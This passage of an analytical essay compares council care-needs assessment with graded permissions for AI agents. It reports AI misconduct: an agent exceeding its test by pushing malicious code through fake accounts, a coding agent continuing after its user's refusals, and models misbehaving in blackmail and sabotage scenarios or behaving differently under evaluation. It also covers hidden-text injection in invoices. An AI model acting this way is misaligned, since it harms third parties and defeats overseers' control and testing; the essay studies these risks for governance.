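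1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

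To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing.

The state's contract with Nolla is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made between the Office and two other parties. It lasts twelve months from the launch and relaxes specific state rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Every signatory must agree in writing to any change to the proposal. The contract also states that Utah does not endorse the product.

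The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its general approach in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance, however long it has been running. The office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is close to how Shi and colleagues score an agent's actions.

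Nolla's AI may treat only low-acuity acne, and only with approved medicines that patients put on the skin. Utah keeps these limits the same in all three stages and changes only the supervision, meaning when and how often physicians check the AI's work. This is similar to a care plan with a fixed purpose and a varying amount of help.

These benchmarks give only modest statistical assurance. If the AI caused a serious adverse event in one patient in 50, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Even 500 patients without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 170. This is probably tolerable for acne creams, where serious harm is unlikely anyway. The same benchmarks would be far too loose for heart drugs, or for a council's payments, where a 95% agreement rate could mean one wrong bill in 20.

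No results from the acne pilot appear to be public yet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports on roughly the first three months of an older Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a clinician authorised every request, so these results can't show whether it is safe to remove the clinician.

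In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in a letter that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day, reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) has since met the board to discuss how the office supervises the pilots.

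### One grade for each skill, or one for the agent

The office has also changed how Doctronic reaches its second phase, in which the AI can send renewals straight to a pharmacist. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

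Under the original rule, if 240 of the first 250 renewals had been for common blood pressure tablets, the AI could have started renewing drugs it had handled once or never. A single grade for an agent has the same fault. The invoice agent might earn its grade on hundreds of electricity bills and then use it on a builder's final account, with its deductions and disputed extras.

Grading each skill avoids this but needs much more evidence. With eight medication groups, the new rule would require at least 2,000 prescriptions instead of 250. Rare tasks may never qualify. If the council gets two invoices a month in a foreign currency, collecting a batch of 200 would take more than eight years, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before then. Statistics can't provide a good basis for raising the level of tasks like these, so it is sensible to have a clerk keep approving them, which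 takes little time because there are so few.

How finely to divide the skills is also a matter of judgement. "Paying bills" is too broad, and "paying electricity bills from one supplier on a Tuesday" is too narrow. A reasonable rule is to split a skill wherever the agent's error rate or the harm from an error is likely to change. For invoices, that probably means splitting by amount, by type of supplier and by whether the bank account is new.

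A grade for the whole agent is still useful because some failures aren't tied to a particular skill. If hidden text in an electricity bill can make the agent disobey its instructions, hidden text in a builder's account probably can too. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that the World Economic Forum produced with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that many agents may share one underlying model, so one weakness can affect them all. A council could therefore raise the grade for each skill separately but lower all the grades together after such a failure. This would also suit the evidence, because success on one task is a weak guide to performance on others, and certain failures are a much stronger one.

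### Harmless permissions that combine badly

One objection to grading each skill separately is that two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the council lets the agent update suppliers' phone numbers, reasoning that nobody can steal money with a phone number. A clerk must still approve payments into a new bank account, and she first phones the supplier on the number in the council's records. A fraudster emails to say that a building firm has changed its number, and the agent updates the record. A week later he sends an invoice with new bank details. The clerk phones the number on file, the fraudster answers and confirms the account, and she releases the money. The agent was accurate throughout and stayed within its permissions.

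Spending limits have a similar gap. An agent allowed to pay up to £200 at a time can lose £9,950 in fifty payments of £199. The usual fix is to also limit the total per day or per supplier, but someone has to think of that limit in advance.

The World Economic Forum proposes authorising the whole deployment as one system. Its written record for each deployment covers the tools that the agents share, how the agents work together and what they can do from end to end. One agent for phone numbers and another for payments would appear in the same document. The Forum drew the method from workshops and interviews, not from trials. The document only gives a reviewer the chance to notice a risky combination of permissions. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, which a careful person could check in an afternoon, but more than 1,000 combinations of any size.

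Feng and colleagues' certificates would have a similar effect, since a new tool can require the developer to reapply, which prompts a review of the whole set. The two-outcome rule in care also considers needs together, since two can qualify a person when neither would alone. A permission scheme could apply the same idea to combinations of permissions, as long as one severe danger was still enough to refuse access.

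Larsen and Moghaddam suggest separating the parts of the system. One component would read outside material and write drafts but hold no passwords. Another, ordinary software with fixed rules, would hold the passwords, check the skill's level and carry out the action. An instruction hidden in an invoice would then reach only a component that cannot pay anybody. They concede that the check covers which skill the agent is using but not the content of the action, so an agent that may send emails freely could send the wrong thing to the wrong person. They also concede that their design has no control yet over what an agent may read.

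The separation would not stop the fraud with the phone number either, because a valid request to change a number would pass the check. The rule from Parkinson and colleagues against combining untrusted material, sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world would probably fail too, because the clerk, not the agent, makes the payment. To catch the fraud, the assessor has to ask which human checks rely on information that the agent can change. The council could then keep phone numbers at assist, or have the clerk use a number from the original contract.

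## Formal and informal routes to care and to access

Grades of access restrain an agent only if its access comes through the organisation that sets them. Premise 3 is that most of the access that matters comes this way, and that any access that bypasses the assessment is small or harmless. In care, most help bypasses the assessment, and English law leaves much of the work to family and friends.

### The husband's share of the work

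English councils count a carer's help only after they have decided eligibility. The *Care and support statutory guidance* lets staff note during the assessment what a carer does, as long as this does not influence the eligibility decision. Section 18(7) of the *Care Act 2014* then allows the council not to meet needs that the carer is meeting.

Suppose the 82-year-old woman's husband washed her and steadied her on the stairs as well as cooking. An assessor who counted his help from the start might conclude that she was managing well and had no eligible needs. Under English law, the assessor finds that she cannot achieve these outcomes herself, decides that she is eligible, and only then asks which needs he is meeting. The council might provide no care either way, but the English method gives it a record of what he does and so of what it may have to take over. According to *Section 18*, the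 official explanatory note on that part of the Act, a carer who stops meeting eligible needs triggers a review of the adult's care plan.

The guidance lets the council rely on the husband only if he is willing and able to help. Section 10 of the Act gives him his own assessment if he appears to need support now or may need it later. Staff must find out whether he is able and willing to care for her, whether he is likely to remain both, and what he wants from his own life. They must consider whether he works or would like to, and whether he has any time for education or recreation. He can refuse the assessment. The guidance recommends a separate conversation where appropriate, which seems wise, since a tired husband may not admit in front of his wife that he can't keep caring for her.

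If he has eligible needs, the council may have a duty under section 20 to meet them. It can do this by providing care to his wife, with her agreement, even if section 18 would not require it to. It might send a care worker on Thursday afternoons so that he can go to his bowls club.

Staff do not always ask carers these questions. The government's *Unpaid carers action plan* (2026) cites a survey by the charity Carers UK in which only 14% of respondents said anyone had asked about their ability and willingness to provide care after a hospital discharge. The figure is for hospitals, not council assessments, but it shows how easily a busy organisation can assume that a relative will cope.

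Wales considers the husband's help earlier, in the eligibility test. Under *The Care and Support (Eligibility) (Wales) Regulations 2015*, his wife must also be unlikely to achieve at least one of her personal outcomes unless the council arranges care or gives her direct payments.

As a safeguard, the Welsh rules treat a need as unmet if meeting it, even with help, involves the kind of pain, delay or danger that counts in the English test. If the husband risks injuring his back each time he lifts her out of the bath, her need for help with washing could still be eligible even though she is clean.

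An organisation that assesses access for AI agents has a similar choice. Suppose the council's finance clerks already photograph invoices and use a chatbot on their own phones to read out the figures. An assessor who followed the Welsh order might decide that the office doesn't need an invoice agent, because the staff are managing. An assessor who followed the English order would record the whole need first and then ask how the staff are meeting it. The English order is better here, because under the Welsh order an unsafe workaround could hide the need for a safer tool.

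Section 18(7) would be a bad rule to copy, though. The council can reasonably leave the meals to the husband, who is willing and cooks well. If it left the invoices to the chatbots, it would be trusting other people's data to tools it had never examined.

### How much care bypasses the council

The Health Foundation's *Unpaid care* (2026) estimates that 8.9 million adults in the UK, about one in six, were carers in 2023–25. Other estimates are lower. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Family Resources Survey* found that 8% of people provided informal care in 2024–25, and the 2021 census counted about 5 million carers in England and Wales. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. The Health Foundation's figure includes anyone who regularly helps a sick, disabled or elderly person, and many of these people would never call themselves carers.

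The Health Foundation found that 61% of carers provided less than 20 hours of care a week, while 22% provided 35 hours or more. Councils supported just over 300,000 carers in 2023–24.

*Valuing Carers 2021/22* (Petrillo, Zhang and Bennett, 2024) values unpaid care in the UK at £184.3 billion a year, of which England accounts for £151.8 billion. It multiplies the estimated hours of care by the hourly cost of paid home care, which was about £25 in England in 2021. About 60% of the English figure comes from the 2.7% of the population who provide at least 50 hours a week. The value has probably risen since. Carers UK's *Unpaid care in Scotland reaches £18.3 billion as carer numbers rise* updates the Scottish figure in *Valuing Carers*, which was £15.9 billion for 2022.

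English councils spent £26.9 billion on adult social care in 2021–22 and £34.5 billion in 2024–25, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Adult social care finance report, England* (2025). Informal care in England was therefore worth more than five times what councils spent at about the same time.

The method may well overstate the value of informal care, because a husband who is on hand for 60 hours a week does not do 60 hours of a care worker's job. But if each hour were worth only a quarter as much, informal care would still come to £38 billion, well above the councils' spending. The comparison also leaves out care that people buy privately, which needs no council assessment either. Even on the lower figure, then, only a minority of care depends on a council assessment.

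A care needs assessment is still worth having when people also get informal care, such as a husband's cooking, because its main purpose is to direct public help to the people who need it. Some informal care is neglectful or abusive, but councils have separate safeguarding duties for those cases. The main purpose of assessing an AI agent, however, is to prevent harm, and every dangerous permission an agent gets without being assessed undermines that purpose.

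The Health Foundation points out that limited access to state-funded care can leave people with no option but to rely on family and friends. So some of the informal care in these figures exists because a council turned somebody away. Similarly, an organisation that is strict or slow about approving agents should expect some staff to use them without approval.

### The user who clicks "allow"

An organisation grants an AI agent formal access after some kind of review, but a user can also grant access informally by responding to an on-screen prompt. A coding agent often has to ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file, and she can allow the action once or, in some products, for the rest of the session. She decides in seconds and records no reasons. An organisation may spend weeks assessing the agent and still leave most of these decisions to her.

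Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who work in software make such decisions. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes each. They used the results to write a survey, which 115 others completed. Eight respondents said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

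Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some evidently chose more than one answer. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time. The respondents came through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so they may not be typical. They were also describing their own habits, and are probably less careful than they reported.

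Even so, these users were in effect making a quick assessment of risk, based on what the agent could damage and whether they could undo it. Of them, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 76.6% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. They also considered whether the request fitted the task. A user at her desk knows what she asked for five minutes ago, which no assessor could have known months earlier. The husband has the same advantage over a social worker who visits for an hour.

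Both keep their advantage only as long as they pay attention. One interviewee stopped caring about the requests after seeing many similar ones. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing and only test the result. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were sensible. But an experiment by a researcher named Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, suggests that users often fail to refuse the requests they should. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked even less of the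 overreach than approving each action did.

A user's refusal may not settle whether an agent gets access. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new method complied with the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. This broke no rule, because the user had granted more access than the task needed.

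The carer's assessment would be useful here. Many schemes for graded permission rely on a person to approve what the agent does, as the invoice agent relies on a clerk. Weber and Taneja's planted test cases would show whether she still catches errors. Following section 10, the council could also ask whether she is able and willing to do the checking and likely to remain so, including whether she has time for 200 payments a month and understands what she is approving. Somebody should ask her this without the head of finance present, because the head of finance wants the agent to succeed. If she can't keep up the checking, the council should treat the agent as unsupervised, whatever its official level.

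### Agents that nobody approved

Staff can also connect an agent that their organisation has never assessed. They can pass on only the access they have themselves, so a clerk who cannot open the payroll system cannot open it for an agent. But they can still give an agent a lot of access. Suppose the council keeps the invoice agent at the assist level, where a clerk approves each payment. She is tired of checking, so she installs a second agent in her browser, logs in to the payment system, and tells the agent to compare each draft payment with the order and press "approve" if they match.

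The payment system now records that a human approved every bill, although AI agents are doing all the work. If the browser agent tends to miss the same errors as the invoice agent, the share of drafts that get corrected will fall towards zero. The head of finance may mistake this for proof that the invoice agent should have more permissions. The unapproved browser agent also has the clerk's full access to the payment system, including functions that the council deliberately withheld from the invoice agent.

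Informal use of AI is common even among security professionals. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), published in July, reports that 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains cybersecurity staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and asked 57 senior leaders separate questions. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36% of the practitioners did. Some of these programmes may be documented but little used in practice.

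Using AI without a policy is not the same as breaking one, and asking a chatbot to explain a virus does not give an agent any power. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey in November 2025 that comes closer to the clerk's case. It covered 2,000 employees of larger companies in the UK and the US, and 49% said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, a trade report on the same survey, adds that 51% connect unapproved AI tools to other work systems.

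These two percentages cannot both describe the whole sample, because anyone who connects an unapproved tool is also using one. The 51% presumably applies only to people who use such tools, so about a quarter of all employees would have connected one. BlackFog sells protection against such use and so has an interest in a high figure, but even half that number would indicate a serious gap in an organisation's controls.

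Controls on formal access alone may therefore cover only a minority of the access that agents have. The evidence for this is much weaker than for care, because nobody has made an estimate for agents like the one Petrillo and colleagues made for carers. The surveys count people, so an employee who once used a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as much as a clerk who has given an agent control of the payment system. Unapproved tools probably account for a large share of everyday AI use but a smaller share of the actions that could do serious damage.

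### Whether administrators can close the informal route

One reply is that an organisation doesn't have to tolerate informal access. A council can't stop a husband from cooking for his wife, and it would be wrong to try, but its IT administrators can prevent staff from installing software on work computers, block the websites of unapproved AI services, and require permission before any outside program connects to email or files. If these measures work, an organisation can make premise 3 true by enforcing it.

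They seem to work partially. TechCentral.ie reports figures from the security company Netskope, based on cloud security data for October 2024 to October 2025 rather than a survey. Among employees who used generative AI at work, the share who did so through personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year. That is a large improvement, but nearly half still used accounts that their employers do not oversee. The organisations in the data were presumably Netskope's customers, which had already paid for some monitoring, so others may well do worse.

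The fall doesn't show that blocking was responsible, either. Use of company-approved accounts rose over the same period, and many employees may have switched because their employer gave them a decent tool. In the survey that TechIntelPro describes, 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if there was no approved option. Chris Cochran, a security executive at the SANS Institute, argues in Bromiley's report that telling people not to use AI just leads them to hide their use. This is one expert's opinion, but it fits the employees' answers.

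Administrators also have to know what to block. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* describes a survey of 600 IT leaders by another security company, Cato Networks. It found that 61% of their organisations had discovered unauthorised AI tools, but only 26% had any means of monitoring AI use. The true figure is probably higher than 61%, since organisations that don't look will find less. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, points out that employees can create risk with public tools or with AI embedded in other products. Blocking a website doesn't block an AI feature that a supplier has added to an approved spreadsheet program.

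Cochran instead recommends that an organisation find out about informal use. It should put someone in charge, list the AI tools that staff already use, write a one-page policy, brief the team, and review the situation after 90 days. The government is taking a similar approach to informal care. It has promised, in its action plan, a section of the NHS App where people can indicate that they look after someone. It has also commissioned a pilot study to find better ways of surveying carers, including those unknown to their council or GP. The government wants to find carers to support them, whereas an organisation that lists its staff's AI tools will want to stop the use of some. But employees are unlikely to report a tool if they expect to lose it and get nothing in return.

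Protecting a particular action is more reliable than trying to block every unapproved tool. The council cannot keep up with every AI product on the market, but it may have only one payment system. It could require the clerk to touch a fingerprint reader each time she releases money. An unapproved agent in her browser could still fill in the form and press the button, but no money would move until she touched the reader. She might still approve a payment without reading the invoice, so the council would also need to check how well she reviews payments.

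The same method would suit a few other actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details or deleting records. It is much less useful for controlling what an agent can read, because a clerk can copy or photograph anything on her screen. Premise 3 is therefore reasonable for the few actions where the organisation controls the final step, but doubtful for most of the information that staff handle.

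Before refusing a permission, an assessor should consider whether staff will get the same access informally. The council can enforce a ban on agents releasing payments. But if it bans AI tools from reading invoices, some clerks will probably keep using AI on their phones, and suppliers' details will go to companies with which the council has no contract. The council would do better to approve one tool that can read invoices and do nothing else.

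## Whether the assessment can be trusted

Even if a council controls every route into its payment system, a bad assessment can lead it to give an agent the wrong permissions. Premise 4 is that assessors' findings are accurate enough to act on. They may not be, because the assessor may prefer one answer, a second assessor might reach a different one, and the person or agent being assessed may not behave as usual.

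### When the assessor also pays

Gloucestershire County Council assessed Mr Barry, a disabled man of 79, as needing help at home, including cleaning and laundry. It later withdrew these services because it was short of money. Mr Barry went to court, and the judges had to decide whether a council may consider its budget when assessing a person's needs.

Mr Barry relied on section 2(1) of the Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act 1970, which required councils to provide certain services if they were satisfied that a disabled person's needs made them necessary. In 1995 the High Court ruled that councils could weigh a person's needs against those of other disabled people in the area and the money available, but had to reassess the person before cutting their services, according to *Gloucestershire County Council ex p Barry, Mahfood, Grinham, and Dartnell* (2017), a case summary from the legal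 advice charity CASCAIDr. In June 1996 the Court of Appeal held by two to one that councils could not consider their resources at all, as The Independent's *Resources irrelevant to care needs decision* (1996) reported. The House of Lords reversed this by three to two in *Regina v. Gloucestershire County Council, ex parte Barry* (1997).

Legal Action Group's *R v Gloucestershire CC and Secretary of State for Health* reports that the majority held "needs" and "necessary" to be relative terms. Whether a man needs his laundry done weekly or fortnightly depends on the standard of living the council is trying to secure, and the council considers cost when choosing that standard. Lord Lloyd dissented, replying that a child needs new shoes from time to time whether or not his parents can afford them.

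But the judges also ruled that once a council had accepted that a service was necessary, a shortage of money did not excuse it from providing the service, as The Independent's *Law Report* (1997) explains. This gave a council in financial trouble a reason to find less need in the first place. Graham Kilpatrick, who chairs a panel that allocates care money in Midlothian, Scotland, describes the same pressure in Miller's *Adult social care eligibility criteria*. He explains that a council cannot lawfully leave an eligible need unmet just because its budget is too small, and that the way round this is to tighten the criteria.

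The government was content with the ruling. Lord Burlison, speaking for it in the House of Lords in 2000, said the judgment had only confirmed what the Department of Health had always believed the law to be (Hansard, 2000). In 2012 the UK Supreme Court convened seven justices to reconsider the point in a disabled man's case against Cambridgeshire County Council. But it emerged at the hearing that the council had not relied on a lack of resources, so the justices left the Barry ruling as it was. *Seven justice Supreme Court throws significant doubt on whether resources are relevant* (Brick Court Chambers, 2012) nevertheless reads the judgment as a sign that a council may not be able to consider its budget when it first assesses need.

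For adults in England, the *Care Act 2014* then replaced the section that Mr Barry had relied on, and a council can no longer tighten the eligibility test when money is short. It may consider its budget when choosing between suitable ways of meeting an eligible need, but not when deciding whether to meet it. Cost presumably influenced where ministers set the threshold, but the person assessing someone in Mr Barry's position today no longer has any say in that.

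Staff can still limit spending in less visible ways. *Person-centred process?* (Leishman, Meers and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on "gatekeeping", in which screening calls, referrals elsewhere and brief first assessments keep people from getting council help. Concerns that social workers were becoming gatekeepers go back at least to the 1990s. The law keeps the adult's finances out of the needs assessment, but Leishman and colleagues report that this does not always happen in practice.

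A social worker may therefore be both the 82-year-old woman's best advocate inside the council and one of the people protecting its budget. These roles don't always conflict, since money saved on one person can pay for another's care. But gatekeeping is hard to measure, because there is no assessment to check when someone is turned away on the phone. Kilpatrick said his panel approved most requests, but that it was less clear how many people staff had screened out before their cases reached it.

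AI developers have a similar conflict of interest. They test models that they also hope to sell, which gives them a financial reason to find too little risk, just as a council has a financial reason to find too little need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed its own models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One section concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend, was low.

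METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

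A care assessor who finds every applicant ineligible will be right about some of them, but those findings don't help anyone tell who is eligible. Similarly, Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but its assessment is little evidence for that conclusion if the same methods would have led to it for a dangerous model.

Anthropic also writes the thresholds it judges its models against, and its August report updates two of them. An update may make a threshold stricter, but Anthropic can move its thresholds much as each council in England could move its own cut-off before 2015. Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also matters. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed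 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The finance office faces the same temptation with its invoice agent. Suppose it plans to promote the agent once clerks correct no more than 2% of its drafts, but the rate stays at 3%. If a clerk then resigns, the office may be tempted to accept 3%. The council could avoid this by having someone outside the finance office set the limit before testing starts and requiring that person's agreement to any change.

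### Whether a second assessor would agree

Leishman and colleagues describe access to care before 2015 as a "postcode lottery". The national test ended the variation caused by councils' different cut-offs, but two assessors applying it can still judge the same needs differently.

The most direct way to measure such disagreement is to give staff in several councils the same written case and compare their decisions. Comparing councils' everyday practice gives only indirect evidence, because their residents differ too. Leishman and colleagues report that councils have wide discretion over how they assess people and that practice varies substantially. In one study they cite, some councils assessed carers by phone, others visited them, and some paid a voluntary organisation to do the assessments. An assessor on the phone and one who visits could easily form different impressions of the same carer,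 though the study does not show how often they would reach different decisions.

The Barry case is a small example of inconsistency. Three judges in the Court of Appeal and five in the House of Lords considered his case under the same section of the Act, and across the two courts four favoured Mr Barry and four the council. They disagreed about what the law meant rather than about his circumstances, but assessors also have to interpret words, such as "significant" in the eligibility test.

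A cut-off also means that a small disagreement between assessors can decide whether someone is eligible. Suppose one assessor decides that the woman of 82, who takes fifty painful minutes to wash, is unable to maintain hygiene, and another disagrees. If her only other difficulty is using her home safely, the first assessor finds two outcomes she can't achieve and the second finds one, so only the first finds her eligible.

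The same agent can get different results on the same test, because a model's output is partly random. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

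Nine in 43 is about 21%. At that rate, a tester who ran the test once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester who ran it five times would still miss the problem about 31% of the time, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent.

Small changes to a test can also affect the result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved less often when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used randomly chosen names. The researchers suspect that under another name the model is more likely to continue the scenario as a dramatic story and less likely to behave as Anthropic trained Claude to.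 A council that renamed its invoice agent would probably not expect to reassess it. The experiment covers one model and an extreme scenario, so it doesn't show that the name would affect how the agent reads bills, but it is a reason to test the agent under the name and instructions it will have at work.

Pass marks cause the same difficulty for agents as for the woman of 82. If the invoice agent's true error rate is exactly 2%, and it passes when a clerk corrects no more than 4 of 200 drafts, it would pass about 63% of the time. Two offices that each ran this test on the same agent would disagree nearly half the time, even if the clerks made no mistakes. An agent with an error rate well below or well above the limit would get much more consistent results, so a council should worry most about borderline cases.

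Inconsistency is easier to deal with in agents than in people. A social worker can't assess the woman 43 times, and the repetition would exhaust her. A council can run the same 200 old invoices through an agent every night for a week, with some variations in layout and wording, and record the worst result as well as the average.

### Behaviour under assessment

Kilpatrick thought his panel approved most requests because practitioners knew the criteria and presented their cases to show a need that met them. He was deliberately arguing for eligibility criteria and took this as a sign that they worked. It could also mean that staff learn which phrases get requests approved. "Takes fifty minutes to wash, in pain" is more likely to succeed than "washes with some difficulty", even if both describe the same morning.

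Writing a case this way can make it more accurate, because the criteria prompt the social worker to ask about pain and time, but it can also exaggerate a need. What the social worker writes doesn't change the woman's arthritis, and the council can send somebody else to check. An adult who understates or exaggerates her difficulties during the visit is harder to assess, though staff can compare what she says with what her family reports and what they see in her home themselves.

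An AI agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model could recognise every test and still be invariant, like a driver who notices a police car but was already keeping to the speed limit.

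AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Almost none of those tests therefore show how the model behaves when it does not consider this possibility. But the figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved any better as a result. Nor does it show how often the model considers the same possibility during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, considering the possibility could not explain a difference in behaviour between tests and real use, but if it were 2%, the model could hide such a difference much more easily.

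According to cheema, in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic's figures don't contradict AISI's 96%, because the tests differed and Anthropic's definition is stricter. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might do something reckless because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

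Mythos 5 seems to have done the latter in AISI's hacking test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent how it would behave is therefore a poor substitute for watching it, just as a care assessor learns less from being told "I manage fine" than from seeing the bathroom.

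Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Failed tests are then more informative than passed ones, because they show that the agent can behave badly in at least some circumstances. A pass may mean that the agent is safe, or only that it behaves well in tests. According to XenoSpectrum, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

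Test scores can also mislead when a model has not detected that it is being tested, because its developer may have trained it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with three fictional scenarios in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI did not misbehave, but the rate fell only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also tended to reason about its ethics and values.

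Training on cases like the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which used different situations. It mostly made the test less useful for finding the problem. Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much training data, and the model also did better in an older version of the audit.

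These results show that a better test score does not guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. They don't show that the model recognised the test or tried to deceive anyone, since a narrow lesson would have the same effect. They also don't show that alignment training never carries over to new situations, because training on the advice conversations did. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind Anthropic's current models, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two kinds of training.

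The council could have the same problem even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose it sends the supplier the 200 invoices on which the agent did worst, and the supplier uses them to improve the agent. A second test on the same invoices would show a large improvement, but nobody could tell whether the agent had become better at reading invoices in general or only at reading those 200. The council should keep some test invoices that the supplier never sees.

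### Checking the assessors

Some of the checks on care assessors work by giving more power to the person being assessed. Under the *Care Act 2014*, a council must arrange an independent advocate for an adult who would have substantial difficulty taking part in the assessment and has no suitable friend or relative to support them. The woman of 82 would probably not get one, because her daughter can speak up for her. The advocate argues for the adult and does not have to be neutral, since the council already has people thinking about its budget.

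Written reasons make a decision easier to challenge. If the council's letter says the woman "washes independently", her daughter can reply that washing takes her fifty minutes and hurts. The daughter can complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which can find fault with how the council reached its decision and recommend that it reconsider. As a last resort she can go to court, as Mr Barry did.

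These remedies depend on people knowing there is something to challenge. Leishman and colleagues cite a Healthwatch York study in which only two of 11 people who had recently had a needs assessment knew they had been assessed. They also interviewed 21 people with experience of assessments, mostly carers or relatives, who saw the system as a maze. The interviewees wanted staff to treat them with dignity, be open about the process and take responsibility for moving it along. The sample was small and recruited online, so it probably under-represented people who struggle with computers, who may well find it even harder to complain.

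Complaints work less well for agents because the errors that matter are wrongful approvals rather than wrongful refusals. Someone wrongly refused care has good reason to object. When a council wrongly gives an agent a permission, the finance office is pleased, and the suppliers who may lose money don't know there was an assessment. The suppliers, rather than the agent, could use an advocate. The council could ask one of its auditors to argue against each new permission, and give suppliers a phone number outside the finance office for reporting wrong payments.

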